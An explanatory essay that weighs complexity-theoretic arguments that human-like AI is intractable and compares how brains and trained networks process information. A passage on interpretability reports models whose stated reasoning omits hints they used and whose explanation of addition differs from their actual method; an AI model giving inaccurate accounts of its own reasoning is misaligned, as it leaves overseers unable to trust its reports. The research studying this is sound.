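### Problems that take too long

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the time grows like 2ⁿ instead, even modest cases take too long to solve. For *n* = 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish *n*² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but 2ⁿ steps would take it about 40 trillion years.

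Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In 3-SAT, for example, anyone can check a proposed setting of the variables by going through the list of conditions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) puts informally as whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable".

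To show that a problem is hard, people usually use a reduction, a way of solving one problem with a method for another. Suppose someone has a machine that only squares numbers. They can use it to multiply, because

*a* × *b* = ((*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*²) ÷ 2.

For 7 and 5, this gives (144 − 49 − 25) ÷ 2 = 35. So if multiplication were very hard, squaring would have to be very hard too, since the other steps are only adding, subtracting and halving.

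### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, *b*, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples come from a probability distribution, D, which determines how often each pair turns up. Out of all possible behaviours B, only some, Bₛ, are human responses to *s*. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, such that for a situation drawn from D,

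probability that A's response is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(*n*).

Here |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the chance of picking a human response at random, *n* is the length of the situations, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might do two of them, chance is 25%. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², a program that is right 25.01% of the time is good enough. The probability that Ingenia's method finds such a program may also be as small as the margin.

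Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be even harder.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string and *y* is 0 or 1, with a promise that either a fast program of length at most *k* predicts *y* perfectly, or no program within that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard.

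The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method, M.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Run M on the examples many times, with K set to *k*, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M has a small probability of finding a program that beats chance, and running M repeatedly makes up for that. A method that works once in 10,000 attempts on average will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100,000. If no program beats chance, M can't produce one. Running M repeatedly would therefore be a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, so if there is no such way, M doesn't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

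They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because people can apply these to an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not build a mind piece by piece. Even if the pieces were easy to learn, putting them together would have to be intractable, because they hold that the whole task is intractable.

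The theorem's standard is so low that this conclusion is hard to believe. Suppose the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next token. If 100 out of 100,000 tokens would continue the text naturally, a random choice is right 0.1% of the time, and language models do far better than that. Yet van Rooij and colleagues write that current systems fail to meet even this standard. They could answer that text from the internet is only a part of human behaviour, taken out of context. But it is a large part of one of the abilities they say nobody can feasibly reproduce, so there is probably an error in the step from the theorem to the conclusion.

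### Two distributions called D

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) located the problem in step 2. (The reply was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem.) Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction M has to work on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method could be excellent at learning how people behave and useless on those other distributions, in which case the reduction would fail.

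The theorem is valid if the learner M has to learn from every distribution that a fast program could generate. But then it shows only that some patterns that look learnable are intractable to learn, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those patterns.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to image recognition. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one can replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in the well-known ImageNet collection. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is easy for pictures of any size. This second example addresses the reply van Rooij and colleagues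 might make, that ImageNet is a narrow task of limited size.

The mistake is like concluding that a particular 3-SAT problem is hard because 3-SAT is NP-hard. A fast algorithm can solve that problem if each of its conditions involves only two variables. Protein folding may be a similar case. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold is NP-hard in standard simplified models, but neural networks predict the shapes of many natural proteins well. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* suggests that evolution kept only sequences that fold reliably, and so found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Human behaviour might also be a tractable special case, though nobody has proved that either.

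This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Clean data and a low pass mark make it easier, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown which effect is larger.

According to Guerzhoy, one possible answer from van Rooij is that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate it. That condition excludes very little, since a fast program can also generate a distribution in which people answer every question with random letters.

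### Learning by assuming something

Every learner needs assumptions to predict cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a light depends on three switches, A, B and C. The light comes on when only A or only C is on, but not when only B is on. The switches have eight possible settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for the light, and 32 of them fit the three observations. For any setting not yet tried, half of those 32 rules predict that the light will be on and half that it will be off, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either prediction.

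Now suppose the learner assumes that the light is on when an odd number of switches in some group are on. The observations then fit only one group, A and C, so the learner predicts that the light will be off when both are on. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, but this learner needs to try only 100 of them. A different learner might assume that the light is on when *any* switch in some group is on. It would also settle on A and C but predict that the light will be on when both are on, and which learner is right depends on the wiring.

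An assumption of this kind is called an inductive bias, and network designs have such biases built in. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, meaning it looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so what it learned about an ear on the left also applied on the right. This bias suits photographs because objects can appear anywhere in them, but it would not help with the switches.

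Hirahara's hard cases resemble the switches. When a perfect short program exists, *y* depends on whether an odd or even number of certain digits in *x* are 1s. Hirahara notes that it is easy to find a rule that fits the examples, using the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations. Finding out whether a *short* program would work is NP-hard. Writing the rule down as a list of which digits count takes about as many bits as *x* has, so if Ingenia could use a program slightly longer than the situations, she could solve these cases easily. Language models have far more bits to work with. The weights of the LLaMa model from the Turing-test trials take up about 800,000 times as many bits as a novel of a million characters.

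Learning can also be hard without a tight limit on length. The evidence for this comes from cryptography, since Hirahara says nobody has proved NP-hardness in that setting. A good cipher with a secret key produces output that no one should be able to learn to predict from examples. People can carry out ciphers with pencil and paper, so a defender of the theorem could say that human behaviour includes unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. The learner's job may become much easier if the examples include the person's working. If the examples leave out a secret key, the learner fails, but so would any person who hadn't seen the key.

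### Children and evolution

Children seem to be the most obvious counterexample to the theorem's intended conclusion. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, from far fewer examples than a language model gets. If computationalism is true, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, children's brains do this by computation. A reasonable reply is that children are born with a great deal of useful structure that engineers haven't identified. But in that case engineers are held back by not knowing the right inductive bias rather than by an intractable problem.

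Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a bolder argument from evolution. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that talk. If producing them is intractable, then either evolution was exponentially lucky or P = NP, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ. The argument is too quick because evolution, unlike Ingenia, didn't have to match a pattern of behaviour specified beforehand. Any creatures that survived would do. The children are better evidence because they do have a pattern to match.

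### The argument in 2026

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. They rely on the 2024 theorem and don't offer a new proof. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

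They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Sailors had tables that predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them, and Guest says that an AI system that predicts what people will do needn't explain why they do it. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful. But the argument is about whether a machine uses the same process as people, and a machine could match the results of human thought perfectly without explaining it.

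The 3-SAT algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October 2026 refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they don't settle the dispute. The Ingenia theorem depends on a different assumption, that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, solves every problem in NP, and that remains open. An algorithm can beat exponential time and still be too slow to use. If its running time grew like 2 to the power of √*n*, for instance, a case of size 10,000 would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "astronomical" computing demands, but NP-hardness alone never guaranteed exponential growth, and the new algorithms show that 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, doesn't need exponential time.

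### What a valid proof would have to specify

Guerzhoy leaves open whether someone could repair the proof. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour that specifies which situations arise, how often, and which responses count as human, and no one has anything close to one.

Even with such a definition, the proof would have to cover a whole family of distributions, such as all the languages and customs a human community could have, because the answer for a single fixed distribution could be built into the learner beforehand. If some program behaves as people do, then a "learner" that ignores its examples and prints that program succeeds. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but a proof that it doesn't exist would contradict the computationalism that van Rooij and colleagues accept. A proof about the family would also have to show that NP-hard problems can be encoded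 as its members, and that they stay hard for a learner whose inductive bias includes everything the members have in common.

A proof that rules out human-like machines in practice would also have to show, with numbers, that learning becomes infeasible for situations no longer than everything a person sees and hears in a lifetime. NP-hardness alone doesn't show this, because it describes how difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit, and a person's lifetime experience is finite.

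## How people and trained networks process information

A machine could match people's results by a different process. Some differences in process are easy to measure, such as how much information brains and computers take in, how much energy they use and how much experience they learn from.

### Ten bits a second

People act on very little of what they sense. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 10 bits a second for most deliberate tasks. One of their examples is a fast typist copying out 2 words a second, at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's rate is

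2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

The rates for other tasks are similar. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds, which is almost 18 bits a second. People memorise random binary digits at about 5 bits a second and read at between 28 and 45. By contrast, the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

These rates count only what matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. The rates also leave out what the brain does unconsciously. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who says including processes such as walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he finds the argument about deliberate tasks convincing.

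By the same measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces roughly 400 bits a second. This is 40 times the typist's rate, but it differs only in degree. The LLaMa model from the Turing-test trials also does a huge amount of computation for a small output, performing about 810 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which carries about 4 bits.

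Zheng and Meister are puzzled that people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although their eyes send the brain a million signals in parallel. A transformer processes all the words of a prompt in parallel, and a data centre can run thousands of copies on different problems, though each copy writes its answer one token at a time.

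### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Kucherov, Dolgikh and Podelskyi, *Learning under constraints*, 2026). This figure is hard to compare with the power of a computer that serves many people at once, so energy per task is a better measure.

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median estimate of 0.31 watt-hours for a single query to a leading model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports energy measurements for models that do well at AIME, an American school mathematics competition. *TokWatt* (2026) estimates the energy used for a whole task delegated to a coding agent.

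| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | How long a brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.31 | about 1 minute |
| One correct AIME answer | 1.5 to 50 | 4.5 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| One delegated coding task | 150 (60 to 290) | 7.5 hours (3 to 14.5) |

People who take the AIME have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A brain uses 4 watt-hours in that time, and the most efficient models already use less than that per problem. The figure for coding is much less certain because it comes from individual users' logs and estimates of the energy per token.

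Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that the fair way to compare AI with people is by the energy each needs to answer a question once trained, and that AI has probably caught up on that measure (Fortune, 2026). He may well be right about short answers, but training a model takes far more energy than a person uses to learn. Meta reported that training the LLaMa model took 30.84 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the same energy would run more than 6,000 brains to adulthood. However, millions of people can use one trained model, whereas every person has to learn separately.

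*Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also finds that brains use orders of magnitude less energy to learn over a lifetime. This may be partly because brains save effort where they can. IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* describes a study suggesting that the brain puts less effort into predicting the next word at the boundaries between sentences and major phrases. A standard transformer, by contrast, does much the same arithmetic for every token.

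### What a child hears

Children also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bigger is not always better* that American children hear under 100 million words by adolescence, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens. Adjusting for tokens that are shorter than words, Llama 3's training data had about 100,000 times as many words.

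*A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites estimates that infants hear anywhere from a few hours of speech a year to several thousand, depending on what counts. Even 4,000 hours, at 150 words a minute, would be only 36 million words a year.

Language models can learn most of the grammar tested by BLiMP without training on trillions of words. BLiMP uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP is one of the main tests in the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers have competed since 2023 to train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that the best models scored 81% after training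 on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, against about 90% for individual people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Rarer constructions are much harder for the small models. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Someone who had heard only simple sentences might move the first one and say "Is the man who tall is happy?", but children hardly ever do. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they hear too few sentences that would show them the other rule is wrong. Bazin and colleagues report that small models do barely better than chance at forming questions. They conclude that these results don't settle whether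 Chomsky was right.

The small models also have help that children don't. Their text comes already divided into words, and developers may train them on it ten times. But children hear tones of voice and see what people are pointing at, which transcripts leave out.

Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn by different computations, because models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. The inference is probably true, but this result is weak support for it. If gestures and shared attention are what make such talk useful to a child, a model that gets only the words would not benefit from it.

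### Learning that stops

Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed after release, whereas people go on learning all their lives. One reason for fixing the weights is that new training can erase old knowledge. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Brains mostly avoid this, and Kucherov and colleagues suggest that consolidating memories during sleep helps.

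Another difference, according to *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), is that living things choose where to look and what to try, and they learn from the results, while developers have trained AI systems mostly on material that people had already produced. That account of AI training fits next-token prediction well. It is less true of the later training in which models write code or use a computer and get rewards for success, although developers still choose the tasks.

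A model with fixed weights can learn temporarily from its prompt, and it can keep notes, as the ARC-AGI-3 agents did. Its position is a little like that of Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation, reason and do crosswords. Nobody concluded that he had stopped thinking, so lifelong learning can't be a requirement for thought. Digital machines can also keep learning, since developers can resume training at any time, though they need a way to do so without destroying what the model already knows.

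### John loves Mary

People can recombine what they know. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this ability is built into thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words, and that the mind can rearrange those parts.

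A neural network isn't built with such parts. Someone could build a network with a unit that stands for "John loves Mary" and no way to represent "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could also build a network that represents both, but they objected that the theory of networks doesn't explain why every normal mind is systematic. If a network were systematic because it carried out operations on symbols, they said, the symbols would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

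Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the mind was a symbolic computer, so their argument wasn't meant to show that thought isn't computation. If it succeeds, it supports one way of programming a digital machine over another. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar in which "Mary" may only follow the verb.

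Experiments at first supported Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice", and also "jump" by itself. The networks almost always failed at "jump twice".

Five years later, Lake and Baroni got a much better result. They gave 25 people a few examples of an invented language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle, "lug" a blue circle, and "dax fep" three red circles. They then asked them to work out new phrases such as "lug fep", which should mean three blue circles. People answered correctly about 81% of the time. A transformer with only 1.4 million weights did about as well, and it made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle. Lake and Baroni had trained it on a long series of similar languages in which the words' meanings kept changing, so memorising them was useless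 and the network had to learn to combine words.

This refutes the idea that an ordinary network can't be systematic, but it doesn't show that networks become systematic without the right training. The people needed no such training in the laboratory. On other tests, the same method failed completely with sentences that were longer or had new structures.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a large set of celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who her son was. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. A model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can usually work out that B is A. But training on "A is B" changes the weights in a way that helps the model get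 from A to B, and may do little to help it get from B to A.

People have milder versions of the same trouble. Most find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, and the psychologist Jean Piaget reported a small boy who said he had a brother but that his brother had none. Still, an adult who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother doesn't normally need to be taught that he is her son.

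More training seems to help. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks could handle new combinations if they were large enough and their training covered the possible combinations well. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits that let a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears before combining words freely.

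### Predicting what people choose

A network that makes the same choices as people, and even the same mistakes, might also work as they do. Marcel Binz and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale in 2025 with a model called Centaur. They wrote out the results of 160 psychology experiments as text, covering over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They further trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on these transcripts. It learned to predict people's choices, such as which of two slot machines someone would try next, from the instructions and everything that had happened so far.

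Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by the probability it gave to the choices people made, using participants who were not in its training data. Its average score was equivalent to giving each choice a probability of about 64%. The equivalent figures were about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments and about 56% for the unmodified Llama. Centaur also beat the unmodified Llama on three new tasks: a familiar experiment with a different cover story, an experiment with three options where the training version had two, and a set of logic questions of a kind that was not in the training data. Its internal activity also became better at predicting brain scans, although nobody had trained it to do that.

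Centaur is impressive as a tool for prediction, but critics doubt that it reveals much about how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a standard test of short-term memory, in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated 256. A transformer can access any digit in its prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to share the human limit. Ordinary tasks in which people choose between slot machines would not reveal this difference.

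Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task description given to Centaur with an order to answer "J" every time. Anyone who understood the order would have done so, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned to predict choices from patterns in earlier ones, without needing the instructions. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play through experiments without showing it people's real choices at each step, and found that its behaviour drifted away from theirs.

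*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* reports that models predicted people's brain activity even after training on only about as much language as a child is exposed to. A good prediction shows that the model and the brain respond to some of the same features of language, but they may still compute their responses differently.

### How a model adds

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model, with millions of features that were easier to interpret, and followed how some features switched others on. Then they changed the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

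When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

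The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add because adding correctly helped it predict text. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used to add.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So a network that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

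These findings have major limitations. The substitute network's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only about half the time, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments that altered the original network are more convincing than the diagrams, but they cover only a few examples.

People can be wrong about how they reached a decision, so the mismatch between how the model adds and the explanation it generates is not by itself a sign that it has no mind. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the right over the pair on the left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position could have influenced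 it.

People can also be wrong about how they do arithmetic. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child who notices that the 24s cancel can answer at once. Most of the children started answering too quickly to have done the sums, but still told the researchers that they had done them.

A person who carries a 1 on paper, however, does use that step and can report it accurately. The nearest equivalent for a model is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how accurate this reasoning is by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning often affects a model's answer, but it doesn't reliably include everything else that did. People's accounts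 of their own reasons are unreliable in the same way, so misreporting can't be a difference in kind.

### Towers and river crossings

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, questioned whether the reasoning that models write out is really reasoning. It tested models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

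On the easiest puzzles, models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than similar models that didn't. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

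Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test was unfair. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them. He also argued that writing out all 32,767 moves for 15 discs would take more tokens than the models could produce. A model that wrote a short program to generate the moves did well. Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the river crossings. The token limit explains less of the models' failure, because they were already failing at around ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves.

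Small errors could explain much of the sudden failure. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete all 1,023 moves in

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

of its attempts, and all 32,767 moves almost never. People would also lose their place in a list of that length, especially if they couldn't look at the pegs. Shojaee and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so the experiment couldn't show that people reason in a different way.

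When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers, as long as a solution existed. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at eight discs. That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They had the model make one move at a time from a fresh description of the pegs, and chose each move by a vote among repeated attempts. People supplied the procedure, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have discovered it. But it does show that the limit on length came from how people were using the model. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made it very hard to argue that long chains of reasoning are beyond trained networks.

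### Degree, design and kind

Speed and energy use are differences of degree, and on single tasks the machines are already faster and sometimes use less energy. Training on more text can produce results that make up for a network's slow learning, but a network would need a different design to learn as much as a child does from what a child hears. Current networks also have fixed weights, can retrieve some facts in only one direction, and hold 256 digits in memory as easily as seven. These are features of their design, and an engineer could change any of them without giving up digital hardware.

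Some neuroscientists also believe there is a difference in kind. Yufik, Kozma and Kroger (2026), in *Neurobiological foundations of cognition and progress toward artificial general intelligence*, propose that all species can learn but only people can understand. On their account, understanding something means having a model of it in which imagining a change to one part brings to mind the changes to the others. For example, someone who understands triangles and imagines one angle growing will find the other angles changing too. They say that a program that has learned from old games to give checkmate with a rook shows no more understanding than a frog that snaps at a fly.

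This account describes something researchers can look for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for Texas active in the steps leading to its answer, Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Similarly, changing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board changed which moves it predicted. These internal models are small, cover narrow subjects, and contain far less than a chess player knows. But when one part changes, another adjusts to fit, so by this standard trained networks have at least a little understanding.

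Yufik and colleagues may mean something more by "understanding", such as the experience of seeing how the pieces fit together. If so, the way a network responds to changes can't show whether it understands. They think machines could eventually understand, and they expect AI to move from machine learning to "machine understanding" on hardware that uses little energy.
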